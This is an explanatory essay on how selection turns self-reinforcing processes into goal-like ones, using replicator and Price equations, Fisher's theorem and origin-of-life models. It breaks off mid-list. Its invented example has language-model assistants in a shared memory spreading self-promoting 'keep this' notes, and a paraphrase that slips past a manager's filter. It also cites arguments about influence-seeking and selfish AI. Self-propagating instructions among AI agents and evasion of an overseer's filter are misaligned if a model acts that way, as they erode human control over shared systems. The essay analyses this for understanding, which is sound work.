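# How selection can turn self-reinforcing processes into goal-like ones

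## Feedback without a goal, and the claim that selection supplies one

A process is self-reinforcing when its output makes it grow or continue further. Engineers call this positive feedback. Fires, epidemics, rumours, price bubbles and bank runs all work this way, and none of them aims at anything. Biologists since Darwin have had an explanation for how things without aims come to look as if they had them, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since asked how far this explanation applies beyond living things. Roughly, if self-reinforcing processes differ from one another, if the differences persist over time, and if some of them help a process last or spread, then most of the processes still around after a while will be good at lasting and spreading, and may look as though they are trying to do so.

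### A fire and a bank run

Burning wood heats the wood beside it until that catches too, and the new flames heat the next piece. The simplest mathematical description makes growth proportional to size:

dx/dt = rx

Here x is the size of the fire, t is time and r is the growth rate. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(rt), so the fire doubles every 0.69/r units of time. Real fires fit the equation only roughly and only at the start, because they burn at the edge, which lengthens more slowly than the area grows. The equation is still useful here because it includes only the feedback.

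The equation for a fire's growth has no term for a target size. Suppose the fire doubles every hour and has reached 8 hectares when firefighters put out half of it. Three hours later it covers 32 hectares instead of 64. The fire never makes up the loss, and the gap has grown from 4 hectares to 32. In a room with a thermostat, by contrast, the temperature T follows dT/dt = −k(T − T\*), where the target T\* is the thermostat's setting and k measures how strongly the heating and cooling respond. If someone opens a window for a minute, the gap between T and T\* widens, then shrinks again. The gap shrinks whatever temperature the room starts at.

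A bank run has no goal, but this is easier to overlook because people take part in it. Banks let savers withdraw deposits at any time but lend the money out for years, so they cannot pay everybody at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this leaves banks vulnerable to rumours of their own collapse. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022*, the rumour comes true if enough savers rush to withdraw. According to the Nobel Prize (2022) lesson on the same work, this can happen even if the rumour was false to begin with. Each withdrawal gives the next saver a stronger reason to hurry.

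Every saver in a bank run wants to get their money out, but the run itself has no goal, and most of the people in it would rather it were not happening. Once the government guarantees deposits, savers have no reason to hurry and the run ends, whereas a saboteur who wanted the bank to fail would look for another way to bring it down.

### Two marks of goal-directed behaviour

Philosophers of biology have long used two marks to identify goal-directed behaviour, such as the saboteur's or the thermostat's. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called them persistence and plasticity. A thing shows persistence if it returns to its path after something knocks it off, and plasticity if it can reach the same end from many different starting points. A homing torpedo has both, because it corrects for a current that pushes it aside and the crew can launch it from almost anywhere near the target ship. Defining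 goal-directed behaviour by these two marks makes no mention of minds, so a bacterium that swims up a food gradient also qualifies.

Awkwardly, a ball in a bowl does the same. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it is released, even if it is nudged on the way down. Fires raise the same difficulty once they run short of fuel. If the growth equation includes a limit K, giving dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), every fire in the same wood ends at size K, however it began. Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring a separate mechanism to make the corrections, like the speed governor on an engine. But a governor obeys the laws of physics just as a ball does, and it is hard to see how to distinguish the two.

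It is better to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The ball has a little of it. So does the fire that burns out, though the fuel supply determines where it stops, regardless of how one fire differs from another. Since converging on some end state is easy, the important question about selection is whether it produces processes that reach an outcome despite many kinds of obstacles and by more than one route, and whether that outcome is their own continuation.

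### The argument from selection

Variants are versions of a process, program, text or behaviour that differ in some trait. Variation means that different variants exist and new ones arise. Retention means that a trait persists over time, either because the thing that has it survives or because something copies it. A variant's fitness is the number of surviving copies it is expected to leave over one round, including itself. Selection is a change in the variants' shares caused by their traits rather than by luck.

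With those terms the argument runs:

1. Self-reinforcing processes of some kind come in variants. This is a matter of fact, and somebody has to look.
2. The differences between variants carry forward in time. Also a matter of fact.
3. Some of those differences make a process last longer or spread further. Fact again, and often the hardest of these to check.
4. So the population fills with processes whose features look as though someone had chosen them for lasting and spreading. The "so" is a matter of logic. How far the filling goes, and how cleverly chosen the features look, is not.

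The premises closely resemble a well-known summary of Darwin by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. He wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and did not require scarcity, although Darwin had written of a struggle for existence. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules before life to whole ecosystems.

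He was much less impressed by the evidence, complaining that biologists had a superabundance of theory about selection on things other than individual organisms and almost no direct verification. Among the clearest cases he cited were test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. With the inhibitor present, a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand outnumbers the original by about forty to one after an hour. The tube comes to hold mostly molecules that look built to withstand the inhibitor, even though no molecule has aims.

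Selection can also produce the same outcome twice. White-throated rails from Madagascar colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago and lost the ability to fly, probably because nothing there hunted them. The sea then rose and covered the island, killing the flightless birds. After the island re-emerged, the same species flew in from Madagascar and its descendants lost flight again.

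The logical step is less secure than it looks. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) examined summaries like Lewontin's as lists of conditions that are supposed to guarantee change, and found cases where all the conditions are met but nothing changes. One of them, adapted from Robert Brandon, is a population of twelve individuals who differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring on average, and offspring strongly resemble their parents, with a heritability of 0.74, where 1 would mean that differences between parents pass on in full. But some offspring end up poorer than their parents and none end up richer, which exactly cancels the effect of the larger families. The next generation has the same spread of wealth as the last. The conclusion therefore needs the proviso that copying does not itself push the trait back as fast as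 selection pushes it forward.

Godfrey-Smith also pointed out that Lewontin's third condition is too strong, because only the trait has to be inherited, not the reproductive advantage it gives. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, average height will increase in the next generation even if tall and short people have equally large families from then on. Lewontin dropped the requirement in his later version.

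In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues (2021) argued that feedback cycles in ecosystems and societies can undergo selection without reproducing, simply because some spread and persist at the expense of others. In one of their examples, grassland burns easily, fire kills trees and stops new ones from growing, and the cleared ground lets in more grass. They credit this cycle with the spread of grasslands over a third of the Earth's productive land in about 35 million years. They regard flammability as a property of the whole system, since an individual plant would more plausibly evolve to resist fire.

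Transplant experiments support part of this, because they showed that fire, not climate, limits where trees grow in the African savannah. This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but not that it acquired its features by outcompeting rival feedbacks, as the argument from selection requires. Survival without copying also lacks part of the process Lewontin described. Godfrey-Smith treated a pure cull, in which some types die faster and nothing reproduces, as only a part of natural selection. The philosophers Hermida and Okasha (2025), however, accepted in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* that differences in survival alone can amount to real selection, provided they occur within a population. They saw a more serious problem in cases where a single thing happens to have lasted.

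In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler applied Darwin's idea to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, but he still expected the machines to end up supreme.

Recent versions of the claim concern AI. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks have each offered one. Christiano has described influence-seeking patterns, which tend to increase their own share of control over what a system does, and Hendrycks has argued that competition will favour selfish AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks partly by returning to Lewontin's conditions, which they wrote are a minimum that populations can satisfy to very different degrees. Most computer viruses,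 for instance, copy themselves at different rates but have no source of mutations. Selection can make the fastest existing virus common, but it then stops because no new variants appear. A population can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and still produce nothing that looks designed.

### An invented example: notes in a shared memory

In an invented example, a company uses automated assistants, built on a language model, to process its invoices. An assistant keeps no record of earlier jobs, so before each one it reads a few dozen notes from a shared memory. When it finishes, it writes notes for later assistants, some new and some repeating what it has read. Notes expire after a few days. One assistant adds the line "Useful, keep this in the file" to a note about date formats. Nobody planned the line. The model learned from text that people wrote, and office workers write that sort of thing.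 But later assistants tend to follow instructions they read, so they repeat this note slightly more often than others.

The note is now a self-reinforcing process, because more copies in the memory lead more assistants to read it, which produces more copies. Suppose each round lasts a day, an ordinary note has a fitness of 0.9, and a note with the "keep" line has a fitness of 1.1. If 1% of the notes have the line at the start, about 80% have it after thirty days. The best explanation for why the file is full of requests to keep things is that such requests lead to more copies. Features that are explained by their effects in this way are goal-like whether or not anything represents the outcome, and in this case no note does.

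With only two variants and fixed fitnesses, the notes are so far no more goal-like than the ball in the bowl. If a manager deletes nine out of ten "keep" notes on day thirty, their share falls to about 30 percent and is back at 80 percent within twelve days. This recovery resembles persistence, one of the two marks, but the share climbs along the same S-shaped curve as the fire that runs short of fuel.

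The case changes when new variants keep arriving. Suppose the manager installs a filter that removes every note containing the word "keep". Most of the self-promoting notes vanish overnight, but a few survive because some assistants paraphrase as they copy and have written "do not lose this" instead. Later assistants repeat the surviving notes, and some weeks later the memory is full again. No note changed its wording in order to get through, but to the manager it looks like evasion, as if something had found one way blocked and tried another, which the bank run could not do. If the assistants had copied word for word, the filter would have ended the problem on the first night.

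## The mathematics of selection

In the invented company's shared memory, the share of notes with a "keep" line rose from 1% to about 80% in thirty days. The 80% figure comes from an equation that biologists apply to genes and game theorists apply to strategies. This equation follows in a few lines from the growth law for the fire.

### From growth to shares

Let nᵢ be the number of copies of variant i in the memory. On average each copy gives rise to fᵢ new ones per unit of time, after subtracting those that expire. Every variant then grows as the fire did, in proportion to its size:

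dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ

Write N for the total number of notes and xᵢ = nᵢ/N for the share of variant i. The total grows at the average rate f̄, in which each variant counts according to its share, so dN/dt = f̄N. The quotient rule of calculus then gives the change in the share:

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ/N − f̄nᵢ/N = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In the replicator equation, a variant gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly. The change is proportional to the share it already has.

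Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, obtained the equation this way while studying how animals' strategies in contests become commoner or rarer. They did not insist on births, since a strategy also spreads if individuals drop what they are doing and take up whatever is working. They gave a version for separate rounds too. With wᵢ as the fitness of variant i and w̄ as the average fitness, it is

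new xᵢ = xᵢwᵢ/w̄

Anything that affects all variants alike cancels out of this fraction. If the company takes on twice as many invoices and the assistants copy every note twice as often, the resulting shares are the same. Scarcity also cancels out if it affects every variant equally, which is why Lewontin could leave it out of his conditions.

### Eight days or six months

Suppose notes with the "keep" line leave 5% more copies per round than the others. The ratio of these notes to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.05 every round. For these notes to go from 1% of the memory to 99%, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 rounds. At one round an hour, the takeover takes about eight days, and at one a day, about six months.

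A manager would see little change for much of that time. The share rises by 0.05 percentage points in the first round and is still only about 4% after thirty rounds. It passes 50% at round 94, when it is gaining 1.2 points per round. An advantage of 1% instead of 5% slows every stage, and the takeover then needs more than 900 rounds.

The equation leaves out chance because it treats shares as continuous quantities in an infinite population. Chance matters a great deal when a line first appears in a single note. Suppose an ordinary note leaves one copy on average and the new kind leaves 1.05, with the actual number varying randomly each time. The new line then dies out about nine times in ten, despite its advantage.

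The equation also describes many things that nobody would call evolution. If two savings accounts start with equal sums and pay 3% and 5% interest, the second account's share of the money rises along the same S-shaped curve as the notes. Baez (2021) pointed out in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that almost any set of quantities can be written this way if they stay above zero and their rates of change depend only on their current sizes. The fitness of each quantity is then its rate of change divided by its size. So a good fit to the replicator equation is not evidence of selection. Researchers still have to show that the traits cause the differences in growth, for instance by adding the "keep" line to randomly chosen notes and counting the copies.

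### When copies are imperfect

So far every copy has had its parent's trait, but assistants that paraphrase will sometimes lose it. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gave an equation that allows for this. Price meant his mathematics to cover selection of any kind, and one of his examples was a college course. The average IQ of the class can change between the first day and the last because weaker students tend to fail or leave, and also because the course may alter the IQs of the students who stay.

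The equation keeps those two causes apart. Give each note a number z, which is 1 if the note has the "keep" line and 0 if it does not, so that the average of z is the line's share. Let qᵢ be the share of variant i now. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the next round's notes that descend from variant i, whether or not they still have its wording, and let zᵢ′ be the average of z among those descendants. The change in the average is

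Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

As Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, showed, adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits the change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

In the statistical notation that Price used, the same equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The selection term contains Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with the trait. It is positive if notes with the line tend to leave more copies, and zero if the line doesn't affect the number of copies. The transmission term contains Δz, the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies, averaged so that parents with more copies count for more.

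Suppose that 20% of the notes have the line and a fitness of 1.2, while the rest have a fitness of 1.0. Suppose also that the assistants rewrite the whole memory each round, so a note lasts only through its copies. The average fitness is 1.04 and the covariance is 0.032. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness gives 0.031, so selection alone raises the share of notes with the line from 20% to about 23.1%.

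If the assistants drop the line from 10% of the copies, the transmission term is −0.1 × 0.2 × 1.2/1.04, or −0.023, and the share reaches only about 20.8%. If they drop it from about 13%, the two terms cancel. If they drop it from more than that, the line becomes rarer, even though notes with it still leave more copies than notes without it. The two terms also cancel exactly in Godfrey-Smith's example of twelve people of unequal wealth, where the distribution of wealth never changed.

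The break-even loss falls as the line becomes more common, because a common variant competes mostly with copies of itself. When 10% of copies lose the line, its share climbs to 40% and stops. If the assistants drop it from more than one copy in six, it eventually disappears, whatever its starting share. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

Transmission can also make a trait more common, since the assistants may add "keep this" to notes that never had it. Suppose the line has no effect on copying, but the assistants add it to 4% of the ordinary notes they rewrite. The share then goes from 20% to 23.2% in one round, almost the same increase as selection produced. A manager cannot distinguish the two cases from the totals alone. She needs a record of which note descends from which. Anyone who sees a habit spreading among AI systems needs the same kind of record before concluding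 that the habit is good at spreading itself.

Critics have called the Price equation empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who complained that it fools people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replied that he had himself called the equation a mathematical tautology, because it rewrites the same quantity in another form, and that much useful mathematics does the same.

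The equation cannot forecast on its own, as its critics say. Calculating the second round requires a new covariance, 0.0355 instead of 0.032, which we can work out here only because the example holds the two fitnesses fixed. But the equation is valuable for checking explanations. Price suggested taking any explanation of why a trait evolved, such as why deer shed their antlers every year, and imagining a graph of number of offspring against the trait. If the line fitted to the points would be flat, selection did not spread the trait.

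### Selection without improvement

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a theorem that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and many readers took him to mean that average fitness always rises. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, wrote that Fisher's derivation and exact meaning had long been a mystery.

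The popular reading does hold under certain conditions, which show up if the trait z in the Price equation is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derived the result in this form:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + the transmission term

Because a variance is never negative, average fitness cannot fall if copying is faithful and each variant's fitness stays the same from round to round. In the worked example, the variance is 0.0064, and the average rises from 1.040 to 1.046. It would keep rising until every note had the line, and then stop because there would be no variance left.

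Poor copying is enough to break the rule. If the assistants drop the line from 16% of copies, the average falls from 1.040 to 1.039. Poor copying can even let the less fit of two variants take over the memory. Suppose one note leaves 1.3 copies per round, but its wording is so hard to copy that 30% of them come out as gibberish, which nobody copies again. That leaves 0.91 working copies. A plainer note leaves 1.1 copies, of which 5% fail, so it has about 1.05 working copies and takes over. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because in a diagram of fitness the winning variant sits on a broad, low hill, where small errors do little harm. Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it.

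Harris then modeled AI systems that design their own successors, where a descendant may have very little in common with its parent. In that model, average fitness need not rise and can even fall to zero. To prove that it rises to the highest reachable level, he had to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least a fixed minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

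Even with perfect copying, average fitness can fall if a variant's fitness depends on what else is in the population. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. In a version for the shared memory, some notes end with a recommendation of the next note in the file, and others end with an instruction to ignore it. Assistants read the notes in random pairs. When two recommending notes meet, each gains 3 copies. When a recommending note meets a disparaging one, the recommending note gains none and the disparaging note gains 5. When two disparaging notes meet, each gains 1.

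Let x be the share of recommending notes, the cooperators. They gain 3x on average, while the defectors gain 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defectors are ahead by 1 + x at every value of x, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

A single defector's descendants will therefore take over unless chance removes them early. The average gain across all notes is 1 + 3x − x². It keeps falling as the fitter variant spreads, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 2.25 when half do and 1 when nobody does.

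The popular reading of Fisher's theorem fails here because the fitnesses change. Baez wrote the rate of change of average fitness as the sum of the variance in fitness and the average rate at which the variants' own fitnesses are changing. When 90% of the notes still cooperate, the variance contributes +0.32 per unit of time. But each new defector lowers the fitness of every other note, cooperators and defectors alike, which contributes −0.53, so average fitness falls at a rate of 0.21. Baez noted that differences in fitness cause change, though not necessarily progress.

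Price and two later biologists, Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards, concluded that Fisher had meant only the variance part. This reading makes the theorem true but much less interesting, and Ewens thought it lacked the biological substance Fisher claimed for it. Fisher did not expect populations to become ever more successful. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he reasoned that a population's growth rate has to stay close to zero over time, so a worsening environment must usually offset whatever selection adds. Most often the environment worsens because competitors have improved too.

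The same thing happens in a memory with room for a fixed number of notes. At the start of the 188 rounds, an ordinary note leaves 1.00 copies and a "keep" note leaves 1.05. By the end, almost every note has the line and the memory is no bigger, so a "keep" note leaves 1.00 copies and the few remaining ordinary ones leave 0.95. The "keep" notes still do better than ordinary notes, but they now leave no more copies than ordinary notes did at the start, and the company's file is worse.

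Frequency dependence can also keep a mixture stable. Suppose that assistants grow wary of "keep" notes as these become common, so that the notes' fitness is 1.2 − 0.4x, where x is their share, against 1.0 for the rest. Their share then rises when it is below 50% and falls when it is above. If the manager deletes most of the "keep" notes, or pastes in hundreds more, the share returns to 50%. Taylor and Jonker showed that stable mixtures of this general type recover even from large disturbances, as long as every variant survives. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, found a measure of distance from the stable mixture that shrinks steadily as the population approaches it. By the two marks of persistence and plasticity, then, the mixture is a little goal-directed, though it converges on 50% whether or not that is good for any note in it.

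Other populations never settle. In a game with three strategies, Taylor and Jonker found that changing one payoff past a critical value turned a stable mixture into an endless cycle. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes a cycle in which the population's average fitness can rise and fall while its average over time stays constant.

### The same sum as Bayes' rule

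Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The revised probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence, multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Harper and Shalizi (2009, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*) independently noticed that this formula is the round-by-round replicator equation with different labels.

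Suppose an auditor thinks an invoice has a 20% chance of being fake. She then sees that it has no tax number, which is true of 60% of fake invoices and 50% of genuine ones. Those percentages are in the same ratio as the fitnesses 1.2 and 1.0, and her new estimate equals the share that the "keep" notes reached by selection alone.

| Notes in the memory | The auditor's belief |
|---|---|
| Share before the round: 20% | Probability before the evidence: 20% |
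| Fitness: 1.2 against 1.0 | Probability of the evidence: 0.6 if fake, 0.5 if genuine |
| Average fitness: 1.04 | Overall probability of the evidence: 0.52 |
| Share after the round: 23.1% | Probability after the evidence: 23.1% |

The match also holds over the long run. If each clue is 1.05 times as likely on a fake invoice as on a genuine one, and the clues are independent, the auditor needs about 188 of them to go from 1% to 99% certain that an invoice is fake.

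Some biologists have concluded from this that evolving populations learn about their environment as a careful reasoner would. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the match holds only for pure selection in infinite populations, and that many things grow in proportion to their size without inferring anything. In the savings example, the account with the better rate holds a growing share of the money, but no learning takes place. Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, which he noted also approximates other adaptive processes such as reinforcement learning, but this does not imply that every process following the equation is reasoning.

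Bayesian updating is an unusually simple case of selection. An auditor's belief that an invoice is fake does not make the invoice more likely to lack a tax number, whereas the success of a disparaging note depends on how many others there are. The choice of score also matters. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves that if strategies earn their shares by accumulated log-evidence instead of average payoff, as hypotheses do, then cooperation, not defection, takes over in the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who applies a result about rational learners to a population under selection therefore has to check which score the population uses.

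One consequence of the match does carry over. If the auditor gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. A better hypothesis that nobody has thought of gets no weight either. Likewise, in the replicator equation, a variant with no share never gets one. Shalizi described updating as natural selection without variation. He also proved that, under certain technical conditions, when all the available hypotheses are false, weight moves towards those closest to the truth.

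Adding copying errors to the equation only partly relaxes this constraint. Akyıldız (2017) showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that the shares then match the forecasts of a reasoner who thinks the true hypothesis may change between observations, with known probabilities. A variant can now return after its share falls to zero, but the equation still covers only a list of variants fixed in advance.

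So selection did not produce "do not lose this", the paraphrase that got past the manager's filter, but it could then spread it. If one in two hundred of the notes left after filtering had the new wording, and that wording had the same fitness advantage as the old one (1.1 against 0.9), it would fill 80% of the memory in about 33 days.

Selection had also multiplied the notes that assistants might paraphrase before the filter was installed. Suppose the assistants write a thousand notes a day, and one "keep" note in a thousand is paraphrased as "do not lose this". That paraphrase appears about once in a hundred days while "keep" notes are 1% of the file, and about four times in five days once they are 80%. If the manager had installed the filter on the first day, there would most likely have been no paraphrase to survive it.

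## Which self-reinforcing processes can evolve

The notes in the shared memory could evolve because assistants mostly kept a note's wording when they copied it. Fires multiply through sparks and vary in heat and colour, but they don't pass on these traits. A spark from a roaring pine fire that lands in damp grass starts a fire with the heat and colour typical of damp grass.

The biologist John Maynard Smith used the example of fire in 1986 to separate growth from heredity. Heredity is retention through copying, where a copy resembles its parent more than the population average. His collaborator Szathmáry recounts in *The evolution of replicators* (2000) that a fire lacks heredity because its colour, shape and temperature depend on the conditions around it, not on whether a match or a burner lit it. Some chemical mixtures form spots that grow and split in two, and these spots lack heredity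 for the same reason.

The Price equation shows why selection doesn't make fires hotter. Suppose half the fires in a wood burn at 900°C and half at 600°C, and the hotter ones start twice as many new fires before they go out. If new fires kept their parents' temperatures, the average would rise from 750°C to 800°C in one round. But the sparks land on the same mix of fuel as before, so the new fires average 750°C again. The transmission term is −50°C, which cancels the 50°C that selection added. The same thing happens in every later round, however many sparks the hot fires throw.

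### What survival alone can do

A trait can also persist without copying if the thing that has it survives. Suppose the assistants stop copying notes and only delete them. Twenty features, such as a date or a clear heading, each make deletion less likely, and each of a thousand notes has any given feature with probability one half. The average note has ten features. After many deletions, only the best of the original thousand remain, and the best of all most likely has 17. The manager may think it was carefully designed. But further deletion can't produce a note with 18 features if none of the original notes had that many.

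If the assistants now fill the memory with copies of the best note, each with one feature changed at random, about 850 copies will be worse than the original and 150 will be better. If they copy one of the better notes in the same way, and repeat this once more, the memory will contain notes with all twenty features.

A filter works better if new material keeps arriving, but it is still slow. With a thousand new random notes a day, one with all twenty features turns up about once in three years. If the number of features rises to forty, the wait grows to about three million years, while the number of rounds copying needs grows from three to about ten.

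According to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (2025), selection without repeated copying and new mutations may only be able to sort the variants that were there at the start, and the amount of variation can only fall. The paper's example of persistence without copying is a clade, an ancestral species together with all its descendants. A clade cannot replicate by definition, but some clades last longer than others, depending on how many species they contain and how those species live.

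A clade changes as its species evolve. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has based a model of selection on this. As Hermida and Okasha describe it, the model's population consists of potentially immortal things that never reproduce but do acquire mutations, which may come from ordinary selection among their parts. Members with protective mutations tend to last longer. Hermida and Okasha see reason to count this as Darwinian, because selection explains why the survivors have the traits they do.

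Doolittle's model answers the objection that variation can only fall, but the immortals in it have no backup copies. If only one note has 17 good features and one of its features changes at random, the note has an 85% chance of getting worse, and then no note with 17 is left. When the memory is full of copies of that note, most of them can get worse and the assistants can still copy the rest.

In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of tumours, microbial communities and other systems that repeatedly assemble and fall apart. They argued that such systems can improve mainly through repeated filtering of new arrangements, and less by gradually building up inherited traits. They offered this as a way of describing known processes and excluded one-of-a-kind systems such as the biosphere, which have no rival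 arrangements to compare.

### Processes as units of selection

Some processes recur even though the things that carry them out keep changing. Animals often pick up their microbes from their surroundings instead of inheriting them, and the species differ from one animal to the next, but the microbes do much the same chemical work. *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (Doolittle and Inkpen, 2018) argues that selection can act on the recurring process itself. Doolittle and his colleagues call the process the song and the organisms the singers. A song need not have offspring. Each performance helps maintain conditions that favor organisms able to perform it, which makes later performances more likely.

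In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) applied the idea to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. He accepted that the hypothesis makes no sense under Lewontin's conditions, because Gaia does not reproduce, and gave three ways to extend the conditions to cover Gaia. Biologists could count differences in persistence as well as in reproduction, treat the relation of a part to its whole as a form of reproduction, or extend Richard Dawkins's gene's-eye view, in which organisms matter to selection as vehicles for the genes they carry. The song theory takes the last approach.

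Whether to extend the conditions is partly a matter of definition, but a recurring process can still lack heredity, as fire does. If the same microbes produce the same chemistry whenever they meet, each occurrence resembles the last without inheriting anything from it. To show heredity, a researcher would have to alter one occurrence and find the alteration in later ones. Ordinary selection among the microbes may also be enough to explain the recurrence. Microbes that can live on a common waste product leave more descendants, and this keeps the chemical process going even if selection doesn't act on the process itself.

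Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski (2022) concluded in *Community-level evolutionary processes* that experiments give only weak support for selection among whole communities in nature. The experiments have shown inheritance between communities, but only because the experimenters built it into the design.

In Doolittle's terms, the request to preserve a note in the company's memory is a song, and the wordings "keep this" and "do not lose this" are two of its singers. But the assistants paraphrased the request from earlier notes, so ordinary heredity already explains why it lasted.

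### A few types or an endless supply

Even a process that truly copies itself may have few variants to copy. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called heredity limited when there are at most about as many possible types as individuals in a realistic population, and unlimited when there are far more. Prions, which are misfolded proteins that force normally folded proteins into the misfolded shape, have limited heredity. So do the patches of cilia, or tiny hairs, on the surface of some single-celled organisms. If a patch is reversed, the cell's descendants inherit the reversal with no change in their DNA, because the old structure serves as a scaffold for the new one. Selection can favour the normal patch or the reversed one, but there are no other variants for it to act on.

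Unlimited heredity usually depends on parts arranged in order. If a string has k places and each can hold any of n kinds of part, there are nᵏ possible strings. If only the quantities matter, as in a bag of molecules, the number of possible mixtures is

(n + k − 1)! / ((n − 1)! k!)

With ten kinds of part and three places, there are 1,000 possible strings but 220 possible mixtures. With four kinds and a hundred places, there are about 10⁶⁰ strings but only 176,851 mixtures.

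Szathmáry noted that the second formula gives only an upper limit, because a network of reactions cannot maintain every mixture. Most mixtures drift towards one of a few stable states, much as the ball in the bowl rolls to the bottom. A small change in such a network usually disappears as the reactions restore the old state. Cells, by contrast, can copy almost any DNA sequence about equally well, so a change to one letter persists.

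Human culture is the only unlimited heredity Szathmáry knew of that does not copy stored information directly. When a teacher explains Newton's second law, the student tries out ideas until his answers are about as good as hers, rather than copying the connections in her brain. This makes copying inexact, which Szathmáry thought was why cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution. Culture can still carry an endless variety of ideas, because language builds any number of sentences from a small set of sounds. The notes in the shared memory have the same advantage, since they are also made of language.

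### Chemical networks that sustain themselves

Origin-of-life researchers disagree about whether evolution can begin without ordered strings of molecular units. Some think strings like RNA came first. Others think networks of simpler molecules, which speed up one another's production, were evolving before genes existed.

The strongest support for evolution in networks came from a model by Doron Lancet and colleagues, in which fatty molecules gather in clusters. Molecules already in a cluster speed up the entry of certain others. When the cluster reaches a set size, it splits at random, and the two halves tend to resemble the parent in composition. This looks like heredity, so Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos tested whether selection could act on it (*Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*, 2010).

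One study modelled clusters of three molecules, drawn from ten kinds, that doubled in size and then split in half. This gives 220 possible compositions, few enough to calculate how often each turns into every other and how common each eventually becomes. The study then made clusters grow faster the more they resembled a chosen target composition.

One target composition ranked 196th out of 220 in frequency without selection. Selection made it 20.6% more common, but it moved up only a few places and stayed among the rarest. Another target, which ranked fifth without selection, became only 3.6% more common. The most common composition also became more common, although it was not the target, and the order of the top 24 did not change. In a larger simulation, with a hundred kinds of molecule and 1,500 clusters, the population changed in almost the same way with and without selection, whatever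 the target.

Vasas and colleagues concluded that such clusters copy themselves too poorly to evolve. Other compositions turned into the most common one faster than it reproduced itself, so favouring any one composition also favoured many unrelated ones. They did not attribute this to the small number of types, because a system with only a few could in principle respond to selection if it copied them faithfully.

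Two years later, Vasas, Szathmáry and a larger team found a kind of network that responds to selection. The team included Stuart Kauffman, who had helped develop the theory that sets of proteins could sustain themselves. In *Evolution before genes* (Vasas, Fernando and colleagues, 2012), they examined whether such networks meet Maynard Smith's conditions for evolving, which closely resemble Lewontin's. They simulated chains made from two kinds of building block. The chains join and break apart, and some speed up particular reactions. Each network was enclosed in a compartment that grew and divided.

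The answer depended on what the team called cores. A core is a group of molecules that help to make one another, so that any one of them can restart the whole group. The team tested three versions of the model:

- In the original version, the network always formed one core and settled into one state. Selection had nothing to choose between.
- When some molecules could also remove others, the network had several stable states. Kauffman had expected this to make selection possible, but the compartments settled or switched between states for internal reasons, whichever state the team favoured.
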